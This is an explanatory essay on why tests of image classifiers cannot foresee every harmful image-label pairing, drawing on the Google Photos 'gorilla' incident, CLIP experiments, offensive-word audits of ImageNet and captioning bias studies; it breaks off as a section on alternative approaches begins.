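# Why tests of image classifiers cannot cover every harmful label

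## How image classifiers assign labels and how a label can harm

An image classifier takes an image and returns words for it. Each word or phrase it returns is a label, whether it is a single tag, such as "beach" or "dog", or part of a caption. Photo apps use labels to sort and search people's pictures, screen readers speak them to blind users, and video platforms use them to find posts that break the rules. Most labels are unremarkable and roughly correct, but a few demean or stereotype the people in the picture. Developers try to catch those with tests before release, but a test can only catch harmful labels on the pictures it includes.

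The best-known failure came in June 2015, the month after Google released its Photos app. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) explains that the app groups pictures with similar content, such as lakes, and uses the same technology to let users search by word. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old freelance web developer, was scrolling through the groups the app had made from his photos. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), the app had correctly identified his brother's graduation but had labelled photos of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Alciné complained on Twitter, and Google apologised and later blocked the label.

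Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology said in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) that the company had put too few photos of Black people in its training collection and had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its public release. In 2015, Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social, had pointed to obscured faces and to the different contrast processing that different skin tones and lighting need. The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) also quotes him on an earlier problem, in which the software tagged people of all races as dogs.

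This error was foreseeable. Zunger called it "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen" (BBC, *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*). The Guardian noted that, as recently as that May, Flickr's tagger had put "ape" and "animal" on images of Black people. If the former employees are right, Google had too few of the pictures and testers that would have exposed the error, and more imagination would not have helped much. A later case supports them. A person familiar with the incident told The New York Times that Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that the company fixed the fault before customers had the product.

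In another mistake that same month, Flickr's tagger labeled pictures of concentration camps "sport" and "jungle gym." This mistake was different because it is hard to imagine a tester thinking to check for it.

An image and a label form a harmful pair when they do harm together, though each may be harmless alone. The label "gorilla" and Alciné's photo of two friends were such a pair. The label is correct for a great many zoo photos, and the photo itself was ordinary. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) observes that neither the tag nor the image would have been a problem "in isolation". A racial slur is easier to deal with because it is offensive on almost any image, so a tester can find it by reading the labels. To find a harmful pair, someone has to look at the image as well.

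### Taggers, zero-shot classifiers and captioners

Where a classifier's labels come from and how many a tester has to consider both depend on the classifier's design.

A tagger chooses from a fixed list of labels that its makers decide on beforehand. For each image, the model gives every label a score that estimates how likely it is to fit, and the system returns the labels whose scores reach a threshold. Amazon sells such a tagger. Its documentation page, AWS's *DetectLabels*, gives the example of a seaside photo that gets "lighthouse" with a confidence of 98.5, "rock" with 79.2 and "sea" with 75.1. All three labels appear at the default threshold of 55, but only "lighthouse" would appear if a developer raised the threshold to 80.

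Microsoft's image tagger has thousands of predefined categories, and the company advises developers to set the confidence threshold according to the consequences of errors. A photo-sharing app may want few wrong labels, while an insurer processing claims may prefer to miss nothing and have a human reviewer remove the mistakes. Amazon's service applies one threshold to the whole request, so unless the developer filters out particular labels, a word that could insult someone has to meet the same threshold as "sea".

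A zero-shot classifier has no list of its own. The user names some categories in words, and the system sorts images into them with no training for those categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, did this with a model called CLIP. They trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and the task was to work out which text went with which image. The training produces two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and an image and a phrase that suits it end up with similar lists. Classifying a picture then goes like this:

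1. The image encoder turns the picture into its list of numbers.
2. The text encoder does the same for every phrase the user supplied, often inside a template such as "A photo of a {label}."
3. For each phrase *i* the program computes a similarity *s_i*, the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
4. It converts the similarities into probabilities, *p_i* = exp(*s_i*/τ) / Σ_j exp(*s_j*/τ), and picks the most probable phrase. The number τ, which the model learns in training, sets how strongly a small lead in similarity counts.

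The probabilities add up to one whatever the phrases are. Suppose a user offers only "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the image shows a teapot. If the similarities are 0.20 and 0.17 and τ is 0.01, the model gives "a photo of a dog" a probability of about 95%. A high probability means that a phrase matches the image better than the other phrases offered, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the phrase is correct.

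Photo search can run the same comparison in reverse, ranking a user's images by how well they match a phrase. Microsoft warns that its image search always returns something, and that a search for "dogs playing in the backyard" among photos that show only people could return some of those photos. In that case the user, not Microsoft, supplied both the label and the photo.

Captioners and vision-language models write free text. They join an image encoder to a language model, which produces the caption one word (or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a caption is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the image, the instruction and the words so far. Neither the maker nor the user has a list of possible captions. Both zero-shot classifiers and captioners therefore have an open vocabulary, a set of possible labels that nobody fixed in advance. The wording of the instruction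 also matters. *From Codebooks to VLMs* (2026), a paper on climate images in social media, cites studies in which models classified the same image inconsistently when their written instructions were rephrased. It also lists hallucination, a confident but false description, as a continuing concern.

In 2026 most new development uses vision-language models, but much of what people already use still relies on taggers. In September 2028 Microsoft will retire the service that contains its tagger, and it is directing customers to SigLIP, a CLIP-style model from Google, and to generative models such as the GPT series. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a captioning model that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, used to replace more than 1,000 moderation models, each of which enforced a single policy. The captioning model costs about $180 per million videos, against more than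 $3,000 for the commercial models in the paper's comparison.

Google Photos uses a mixture of designs. Google says its Ask Photos feature sends complicated questions to Gemini, its vision-language model, and keeps the older search for simple ones like "beach". *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that users have been able to switch between the two on the results page since July. Apple mixed the designs inside one product some years ago. Apple says photo search in iOS 16 used a fixed-list tagger built on top of a model trained on images and text together. These are announcements from a handful of large firms, so they are better evidence of the direction of change than of market share.

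Wrong labels may be becoming more harmful while the number of possible labels grows. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Photos could finally learn to do your photo chores*, found unannounced code in November that lets Ask Photos find pictures, enhance them and put them in a new album from a single request. A wrong label in a search box produces a bad result on one person's screen, but in a feature like this it could put the photo into an album that the app then suggests sharing.

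### Representational harm and its four types

Much of the early research on fairness in machine learning dealt with allocational harm, in which members of a social group unfairly lose access to a job, a loan, a home or some other resource. Image classifiers seldom allocate resources. They mostly cause representational harm by portraying a social group as inferior, stereotyping it or leaving it out. Katzman and colleagues stress that this harm affects the standing of the whole group, including people who neither appear in the image nor see the label. Labels can cause this harm because people read them and because each label implies that what it names deserves mention.

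The two sorts of harm are harder to separate when a platform moderates posts with a classifier. When Tumblr banned "adult content", it also took down posts from queer communities. Katzman and colleagues count that as a representational harm, though the people who posted also lost something tangible.

One taxonomy divides representational harm into four types. One of these is reifying a group, which means treating its boundaries as natural and visible when they are social and contested. A system that labels a stranger's photo "man" or "woman" does this because it is built on the assumption that gender shows in a person's appearance and that there are two options. The label can reify gender even when the person in the photo would agree with it.

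A label can stereotype a group by applying an over-generalised belief about it, as when a system labels a picture of a female doctor "nurse". A label can also demean a group by suggesting that its members deserve less respect. The 2015 label did this, and the label "costume" on a picture of a religious group's wedding clothes does it less obviously.

Erasing is the type of harm that a search through a system's output will miss, because it comes from a missing label. If a classifier does not return "person" for a photo of someone in a hijab, it erases Muslims. Sometimes the cause is the system's label list, for instance when it includes Christian objects but not "menorah". Erasing can also happen when every label on the image is accurate. Katzman and colleagues imagine a picture of women suffragists marching that is labeled "people", "walking" and "street", with nothing about who was marching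 or why it mattered.

Some harms appear only across a set of images. Certain taggers tend to give men labels for their professions and women labels for their looks. Each label may be correct, and anyone checking the images one by one would pass them all. The stereotype becomes visible only when someone compares the men's labels with the women's. The idea of a harmful pair therefore covers this case badly, although it covers the gorilla and jungle gym cases very well.

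### What a test consists of

A test of an image classifier has four parts. Somebody chooses a set of images, the classifier labels them, a judge decides whether each output is harmful, and a pass rule turns those judgments into a verdict. The judge may be a person, a word list or another model. If the classifier returns the labels *f*(*x*) for an image *x*, the judge is a function *J*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) that gives 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and a simple pass rule requires the average of *J* over the test images to stay below some limit. The judge needs the image as well as the labels, because a label that is correct for a picture taken at the zoo can be harmful for Alciné's photo.

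ByteDance's benchmark for its captioner has most of these parts, though it tests for omitted content rather than insults. Yang and colleagues collected 17,210 videos, 11,476 of which broke the platform's rules, and had each model caption them in at most 150 words. Human annotators had refined a reference caption for every video. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro split those references into separate events, then judged which events appeared in each model's caption. ByteDance's model mentioned 54.3% of the events that broke a rule. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mentioned 36.1%, partly because it returned no caption for the 12.9% of cases it refused to describe. Deciding whether 54.3% is good enough requires a pass rule.

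The rules for passing a test differ widely. Zunger's "never" sets the limit at zero. Microsoft reports that it tested its models for outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups and found that the models "work well for all people". Its next paragraph mentions "rare instances" of wrong gender and age labels, which would count as a failure under Zunger's rule.

Most of the difficulty probably lies in choosing the images. Apple described testing its iOS 16 classifier on collections built to resemble a typical user's library, then gathering extra pictures for weak spots such as poor lighting, older camera sensors and the varied appearance of the people shown. This is sensible, but it depends on someone having noticed the weak spot.

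Katzman and colleagues argue that tags and images can vary so widely that anticipating every way in which the variations could reproduce harmful social hierarchies "is impossible". They make the point almost in passing, to explain why their own four types are not a full list. Elsewhere they say only that identifying all problematic tags, images and pairings beforehand is "likely impossible". Their claim, which they do not prove, is about anticipating harms. A test can reveal a harm that nobody anticipated, provided the sample includes the right image and the judge recognises the harm. Whether tests must also miss some harms depends on how many combinations of images and labels are possible, and on how many of them a tester can check.

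## Why harmful pairs cannot be listed in advance

Katzman and colleagues base their claim on how much tags and images can vary, but a large number of possibilities does not by itself make a list impossible. There are infinitely many even numbers, and a one-line rule identifies all of them. A fuller version of the argument has four steps:

1. Labels are numerous, and they combine into phrases that are labels too.
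2. Every feature in which images can differ multiplies the number of kinds of image.
3. Whether a label does harm depends on the image, on the history of the people in it and on what the product is for.
4. Words, insults and social groups change.

The steps about labels and images use arithmetic to show that nobody could read all the pairs one by one. The argument also needs the steps about history and change, which are claims about society, to rule out a short rule that would pick out the harmful pairs.

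### Counting labels and kinds of image

Suppose a tester describes images by *k* features, and feature *i* can take *v_i* values. A kind of image is one choice of value for every feature, so the number of kinds is

*K* = *v_1* × *v_2* × … × *v_k*

and a classifier with *L* labels has *L* × *K* pairs of a label and a kind. Take eight features (say setting, lighting, clothing, activity, camera angle, image quality, objects in view and who is shown) with ten values each. That gives 10^8, or 100 million, kinds of image. A tagger with 10,000 tags then has 10^12, or a trillion, pairs. Doubling the number of tags doubles the total, whereas a ninth feature with ten values multiplies it by ten.

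Ten values per feature is a low estimate. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, made a similar count for a graphics program that draws a single object. With 13 settings, such as camera position and lighting, and 1,000 values for each, the program can produce 10^39 different images. They estimate that a person sees about a billion images a year. They make an exception for some narrow fields where the context varies little, such as medical scans, in which the pancreas is always close to the duodenum. A classifier that receives only such scans may be much easier to test than a photo app.

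The number of labels grows in the same way. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that outlines everything in a picture that matches a phrase. It accepts any simple noun phrase, meaning a noun with optional modifiers, such as "striped cat". The team trained it on 4 million different phrases and built a benchmark with 207,000, more than fifty times as many as earlier benchmarks had. Users can still type far more than that, since 5,000 nouns and 1,000 adjectives make 5 million phrases with one adjective and about 2.5 billion with two. Nearly all of these are harmless or nonsense, but "suspicious person" is a harmful label made from two words that nobody would ban on their own.

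A tagger scores every tag on each image, so one image tests all 10,000 tags, and 100 million images would cover all trillion pairs once. At 30 milliseconds an image, the speed that Carion and colleagues report for SAM 3 on one high-end chip, a single chip would finish in five weeks. Finding a picture of each kind and judging the outputs would take far more work. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each output would need about 70 working years. A very large company could pay for that, but adding two more features with ten values each would raise the total to 7,000 years. One picture per kind is also weak evidence, since a classifier can get that picture right and the next one of the same kind wrong.

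SAM 3 looks for one phrase at a time, so a tester has to run every phrase separately, although the model can reuse some of its computation on the image.

All of this assumes that the tester has picked the right features. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) cropped 1,352 people out of ordinary photos. They had five versions of CLIP choose a label for each picture from a list of positive labels such as "honest person", neutral ones such as "person" and criminal ones such as "thief". One version chose a criminal label for 28.6% of the pictures, and for 54.2% after the researchers drew a red circle on each one. The share rose in all five versions, by 4 to 32 percentage points.

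The researchers suspect that CLIP learned this from police footage and missing-person reports in which somebody had circled a face. Such images must be rare, because a search of 6 million of CLIP's training images found only 70 with any marks drawn on them. Few test plans would include a red circle drawn on the image as one of their eight features.

### What makes a pair harmful

Katzman and colleagues trace the harm of the "gorilla" label to a long history of dehumanising Black people by likening them to gorillas. Neither the photo nor the dictionary entry for "gorilla" contains that history. A tester who didn't know it might think the error no worse than mistaking a chimney for a lighthouse. Other groups have different histories, so a rule for finding harmful pairs would have to include a good deal of knowledge about the world.

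*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a system does, such as stereotyping a group, from the harm its output causes in the world by entrenching a harmful social hierarchy. By that definition, nobody can decide whether a pair is harmful without knowing which hierarchies exist in the society where it appears.

The same behaviour can also be right in one product and wrong in another. A social media company may remove tags for social groups to avoid stereotyping anyone. Katzman and colleagues point out that a developer serving blind users might decide that erasing those groups is worse than sometimes tagging them incorrectly. A list of harmful pairs would therefore need a separate version for each use.

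Even someone who knows that a pair is harmful may struggle to say why. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026) deals with harmful pairs of images and texts. The researchers tell the model that judges each pair to assume the pair is harmful and trace the reason, but they allow for the model finding none.

Some harms appear only when images are seen together, so testing one image and its label at a time misses them. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests whether models detect danger in groups of images that are each safe separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 71% of the unsafe groups, Claude Opus 4.6 detected 64% and GPT-5.4 detected 59%. The researchers constructed these groups, so the results do not indicate how common they are in real albums. But photo apps show pictures side by side, and 100 million kinds of image make about 5 × 10^15 pairs,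 which is too many to list in advance.

The claim that language changes has less research behind it here, but it is hard to dispute. Katzman and colleagues note that people constantly contest and redraw the boundaries of social groups. Words can also become offensive. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual used the term "mental retardation" until 2013, and Corvi and colleagues use a noun from the same root as their example of a slur. A list that was complete at release could be out of date a few years later. These changes are a good reason to repeat tests, but on their own they would not stop anyone from listing today's harmful pairs.

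### OpenAI's experiment with one extra label

In *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI tested how CLIP would respond to insulting labels. The researchers gave CLIP 21 labels to choose from for 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of face photos annotated by race, gender and age. Fourteen of the labels combined FairFace's seven race categories with its two gender categories. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

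CLIP placed 4.9% of the images in one of the four non-human classes. The share was about 14% for images that FairFace labels Black and under 8% for every other race. CLIP also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the images of men and 9.8% of the images of women. People aged 20 or under were misclassified most often, with about 14% of their images placed in a non-human class and about 18% in a crime-related one.

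None of the 21 labels named a child. The team added the label "child" and ran the classification again. OpenAI's age table gives the share of images that received either a non-human or a crime-related label:

| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
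| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

With the same model and images, adding one harmless word removed nearly nine-tenths of the harmful labels for children aged 3 to 9 but had very little effect on those for adults.

In CLIP's probability formula, a new label adds a term to the denominator, which lowers the probability of every other label by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Adding "child" could therefore replace a harmful label as the top result only where "child" matched the image better than every other label. Conversely, if a user deletes the harmless label that would have come first, the runner-up, which may be "thief", takes first place.

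Users choose the labels after testing ends. *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* (2026) gives examples of the lists that people deploying a model may bring: a hospital's own taxonomy, a warehouse's inventory labels, and classes that no benchmark covers. With CLIP, a tester can save the similarity scores for known labels and find the top-scoring label in any list of them without running the model again. But there are about 4 × 10^61 ways to choose 20 labels from 10,000, so the tester still has to guess which lists people will use.

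Users can choose the threshold as well. Agarwal and colleagues also ran CLIP on photos of members of the US Congress. At a threshold of 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

Some current models depend on the list even more than CLIP does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Omission*, studied detectors, which locate objects in an image and name them. In many detectors, the names on the list affect how the model processes the image itself, so scores saved from one list can't be reused for another. The researchers gave one of these detectors, Grounding DINO-L, lists of only eight kinds of object. It reported about 52% of the objects that were not on the list as one of the listed kinds. In one picture, it reported a vase as a bowl.

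The team then supplied names for other things that seemed to be in the scene, without letting the detector use them as answers, and the number fell to about 10. Results changed little for detectors that process the image independently of the text. Reporting a vase as a bowl insults no one, but a detector that looks for people or animals from a short list could make the same kind of error and report a person as an animal.

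### What later tests found

Later results differ so much from OpenAI's that nobody should treat the 2021 figures as a description of image classifiers in general.

In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on a smaller version of CLIP. The model placed no more than 0.2% of any racial group's images in the non-human classes. Berg and colleagues could not tell from OpenAI's description whether the original labels were single words or sentences. They used sentences beginning "a photo of a", so the different result could come from the model or from the wording.

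The team behind *DataComp* (2023), a project on building better training sets, ran the test on two new models. Neither put more than 0.1% of any racial group in FairFace into the non-human classes. Crime-related labels were another matter, as these percentages for the FairFace groups show:

| Test | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
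| Agarwal and colleagues | 16.4 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 10.8 | 19.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Berg and colleagues | 3.0 | 26.9 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *DataComp*, trained with blurred faces | 4.4 | 24.3 | 8.8 | 14.3 | 23.7 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| *DataComp*, with outside data added | 18.4 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 20.9 | 35.3 | 30.9 |

More training data does not reliably reduce harmful labels. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compares models trained on 400 million and on about 2.3 billion samples. The larger set raised accuracy on a standard benchmark by 1.5%, but it also doubled the score for "criminal" on photos of Black women and multiplied it by five on photos of Black men.

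Models also still label people as animals. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested faces cropped from videos against a much longer list of labels. They used the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard benchmark made up largely of objects and animals, plus "people" and "face". They counted a result as harmful if most of the top five labels came from a set of 18 primates, "pig" and "cockroach". On average, this happened for 72.9% of the people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest.

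Those rates are hundreds of times higher than in *DataComp*, and the list of labels probably explains much of the difference. The researchers added only two labels for people, so at least three of the top five had to be ImageNet's own labels. That would not explain the gap between skin tones, which appeared in every model they tested. Other gaps varied between models. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2, a newer model, did so for 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men.

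### Do harms cluster in a few patterns?

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still think testing is manageable, because most of the trillion pairs are wrong but harmless, like "teapot" on a photo of a dog, and the harmful ones may follow a few patterns that people already know.

Good evidence supports this view. Corvi and colleagues sort stereotyping, demeaning and erasing into 36 patterns. One of these, equating people with babies, animals, diseases or objects, covers the "gorilla" label and all 20 labels that Hazirbas and colleagues counted. Training data also gives clues. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) finds that what appears together in a large training set predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

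A tester can predict some failures without any images. *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* measures how close each class name is in meaning to the nearest name in a model's training list, and uses that closeness to rank the classes by their risk of dropping out of the results. Testers could use the ranking to anticipate some cases of erasing.

A tester may also have fewer cases to cover. If every harm depends on at most three of the eight features, the tester needs to cover only 56,000 combinations of three values, rather than 100 million kinds of image. T-way coverage is based on this idea.

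A tester with only one day should use it to check the known patterns, and Google's 2015 failure fits one of them. But each of the 36 patterns is a template rather than a single test. It has a blank for the social group and often another for a characteristic, and someone has to fill the blanks with actual pictures and labels. Corvi and colleagues designed the scheme for text, not images, and they expect that some groups will need further patterns.

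Flickr labelled photos of concentration camps "jungle gym". The error fits the pattern of denying or minimising a group's suffering, but a tester who knew that pattern would probably not have thought to check for labels of playground equipment. The pattern is much more useful for classifying the error once somebody has found it.

A tester would miss the red circle for a different reason. Calling people criminals is a familiar harm, so a tester could easily include "thief" and "criminal" among the labels. But no list of harmful labels or social groups would have led them to test photos marked with a red circle.

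Familiar harms can also affect unexpected groups. In OpenAI's 2021 test, CLIP gave crime-related labels least often to East Asian and Southeast Asian faces, so a tester guided by those results would have checked these groups last. The *DataComp* model with outside data gave such labels to these groups more often than to any other.

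## Lists of offensive words and the problem of judging outputs

A common way to test a classifier for harmful labels is to look for bad words in its output. The test has four steps:

1. The tester chooses words that the classifier should never return, such as slurs.
2. The classifier labels a collection of images.
3. A program searches the labels for the chosen words.
4. The tester counts the hits and compares the count with a limit, or with the count for an older version of the system.

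The method needs a small change for a zero-shot classifier, because the classifier returns only phrases that someone has supplied. The tester gives it the offensive words along with some harmless ones and counts how often an offensive word ranks first. OpenAI tested CLIP this way.

A word list *W* is a very simple judge, with *J*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) = 1 when *f*(*x*) contains a word from *W*, and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the image *x* only through the output *f*(*x*). This makes the test easy to run, and two people who use the same list and the same images will get the same count. But the test cannot distinguish a harmful pair of image and label from a harmless one, so adding "gorilla" to the list would flag every correctly labeled photo of a gorilla.

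Katzman and colleagues call this an incidence-based approach. They also allow the list to include kinds of image that should get no labels at all, or pairs of a label and a kind of image. A list of pairs would deal with the zoo photos, but somebody would have to look at every image to decide what kind it is.

### The ImageNet audit

One source of words is an audit of ImageNet. The full collection, which is much larger than the 1,000-category benchmark, has 14 million images in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which describe people. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database begun in 1985 that groups English words by meaning. In 2009 they removed every category whose WordNet definition carried a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur", but some racial and sexual slurs remained.

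Ten years later, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, had 12 graduate students mark categories for people as offensive if the word was an insult in itself, or as sensitive if it could offend when misapplied, as with a religion or a sexual orientation. According to Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*, the students were told to choose "sensitive" when unsure. They marked 1,593 categories, or 56%, as one or the other. The team planned to delete these categories along with 600,040 images, about half of those in the person categories.

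The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that 438 of the marked categories were offensive and 1,155 were sensitive. The sensitive categories, nearly three-quarters of those marked, include "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", and whether they cause harm depends on how somebody uses them. If a tester puts them on a list of offensive words, the test will flag many labels that are correct and harmless. If the tester leaves them out, the test will miss cases where a classifier guesses someone's religion from their face.

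The students provisionally labeled the other 1,239 categories safe, but Yang and colleagues stress that this judgment covers only the word itself. They also asked crowd workers to rate how easily each of these words brings a picture to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 158 scored 4 or more. "Vegetarian" and "policyholder" are not offensive, but a classifier could only guess from a person's appearance whether they apply.

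The audit also covered only the categories for people. The labels "gorilla" and "jungle gym" name an animal and playground equipment, so a tester who took a list of offensive words from the audit would have missed both of the best-known errors of 2015.

### Demeaning words in captions

In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) applied word lists to free text. They ran VinVL, a leading captioning system at the time, on 17,360 images from COCO, a collection of Flickr photos, and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images. They then searched the captions for nouns from WordNet's offensive person categories and for adjectives used to judge people.

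The difficulty is that WordNet sorts meanings, while a caption contains words. "Big" has 18 meanings in WordNet. The team's program gave each word its most common meaning for that part of speech, which usually worked. But it took "controller" to mean an accountant, when the word often refers to a video game device, and in one caption it took "pop" to mean a father. The team therefore counted demeaning words in three ways:

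- The lower bound counts a word only if all its meanings are on the list.
- The estimate counts a word if its most common meaning is on the list.
- The upper bound counts a word if any of its meanings is on the list.

They did the same for captions that people had written for the two collections.

| Captions containing demeaning words | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL, COCO | 0 | 0 | 977 |
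| VinVL, Conceptual Captions | 7 | 28 | 613 |
| Human writers, COCO | 13 | 58 | 2,492 |
| Human writers, Conceptual Captions | 11 | 37 | 662 |

For VinVL on Conceptual Captions, the share of captions that use a word offensively is somewhere between one in 2,080 and one in 24. The range is wide because many ordinary words have an insulting meaning that people seldom intend. "Dog" can be an insult, so if that meaning is on the list, a caption about a dog on a beach adds to the upper bound. The lower bound is tiny because few words are insulting in every sense.

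The estimate can also be wrong. One of VinVL's captions, "a crazy clown holding a blank sign", was flagged because "clown" can be demeaning, but the word is correct if the picture shows a clown.

Reading the captions would settle most of these cases. At five seconds each, one person could read all 977 in under an hour and a half. A generous list may be most useful for choosing which captions to read.

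The name "upper bound" is a little misleading, because the bound applies only to the number of captions that contain listed words. None of the three counts includes demeaning words missing from the list, or ordinarily harmless words that become demeaning when applied to the wrong picture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume their lists were complete and up to date. WordNet has no entry for "non-binary" or "genderqueer", so it probably lacks recent insults too.

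They next tested for four harms that depend on who is in the picture: calling Black men "boys", calling women "girls", wrongly mentioning a weapon when the person is Black, and calling Black people animals. VinVL's captions did at least one of these things for 45 images from Conceptual Captions and 27 from COCO, although the estimate from the word lists for the same COCO captions was zero.

Calling women "girls" was the most common of the four harms. But the collections have far fewer images of Black people than of women, so the counts don't show which harm is more likely for a given picture. To find these cases, the team had to compare each caption with labels or captions that people had written. They also had to know the harms in advance, so they worked from what was in effect a short list of harmful pairs, taken from earlier research and reported incidents.

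People wrote a larger number of demeaning captions than VinVL did. COCO has five human captions for each image, which may explain part of the gap in that dataset, but Wang and colleagues think the main reason is that VinVL's captions are less varied. A newer system that writes more varied captions could therefore do worse on the same test.

Wang and colleagues found no especially surprising harms and suggest that their images may be the reason. If COCO has no pictures of some scene, a test on COCO cannot show how VinVL would caption that scene, even with a better word list. Conceptual Captions has a more specific gap because its makers removed images whose original text was pornographic or profane. Pictures that people post with abusive text may be among the most useful to test.

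### Testing the same words again and again

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* and *DataComp* both reuse the seven insulting labels from OpenAI's 2021 test of CLIP. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) criticise the first paper for testing zero-shot classification with only OpenAI's categories.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, copied the seven labels word for word and added "human being". To see what happens when developers train the same kind of model on more data, they tested 14 open versions of CLIP, some trained on 400 million image-text pairs and others on about 2 billion. The test images were portraits of 597 people, all wearing the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression.

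The models almost never chose the animal labels, but they often chose "criminal". In the larger models, the extra data raised the share of Black men given that label from 12% to 77% and the share of Latino men from 2% to 71%. In one of the smaller designs, the extra data lowered the shares, from 99% to 80% for Black men and from 98% to 51% for Latino men. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, which used the same eight labels, had found that more data made the labeling worse, and these results limit that finding to the larger models.

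The finding also depends on which bad words the tester counts. Another chart from Birhane and colleagues, whose figures differ from those above by a point or two, shows where the extra "criminal" labels came from. These are the changes in the larger models, in percentage points:

| Group | "criminal" | "suspicious person" | "human being" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +63 | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | +69 | −75 | +6 |
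| White men | +54 | −52 | −2 |
| Asian men | +29 | −79 | +50 |
| Black women | +20 | −5 | −15 |
| Latina women | +36 | +5 | −41 |
| White women | +21 | +34 | −56 |
| Asian women | +7 | −18 | +11 |

For Black men, "criminal" mostly replaced "suspicious person". Someone who counted only "criminal" would conclude that the extra data hurt Latino and Black men most, but counting both labels shows almost no change for Black men and a rise of 55 points for white women. The group that appears most harmed therefore depends on which labels are counted. Counting "criminal" alone isn't wrong, since it is arguably the worse label.

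All these rates come from a forced choice among eight labels, of which only "human being" was harmless, so they do not predict how often a real product would label someone a criminal. Birhane and colleagues warn that replacing "human being" with a synonym, or changing the sentence around the label, could reverse their results. They still consider the pattern worth reporting because it appeared when they made the most standard choice at every step.

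Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, reused the labels "criminal" and "animal" to test three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, including Hindi, Turkish and Xhosa. Results varied so much between languages that the averages hid the worst results. Some figures differ between the paper's text and its tables, so the size of the variation is less certain than its existence. The method is also limited, because a language model translated the prompts from English, and a translated list cannot include an insult that exists only in Hindi.

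*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) tests a newer type of model, which takes a phrase and highlights the part of a picture that matches it. The researchers combined pictures of different people into mosaics and recorded which person the model highlighted most strongly. The model picked out Black people more often for crime-related prompts than for prompts about occupations, both on FairFace photos and on synthetic images. None of the 2.3 million phrases that the developers used to train the model for this task contains "criminal", "thief" or "terrorist", so searching the phrases for those words would not have revealed the problem. The association probably came from earlier training on other data.

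Using the same words every time lets people compare models, at least when they also keep the sentences and the harmless labels the same. But a low score for those words is weak evidence about other words, as *DataComp*'s very different results for animal and crime-related labels showed. Once a list is well known, developers can also remove its words from their training data and leave similar words in, and no one could tell from a good score whether they had.

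Longer lists help, but even the 374 terms that *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) used on CLIP are a small part of the language. Al Sahili and colleagues summarise the paper's main result as a link between toxic phrases and Muslim, Black and immigrant identities. OpenAI's test could not have found the links to Muslim and immigrant identities, because it sorted people by race, gender and age but not by religion or immigration status.

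### Four approaches that need no list of bad words

Testers don't have to start from a list of offensive words. Katzman and colleagues describe four other approaches, though each requires the tester to decide something else in advance.

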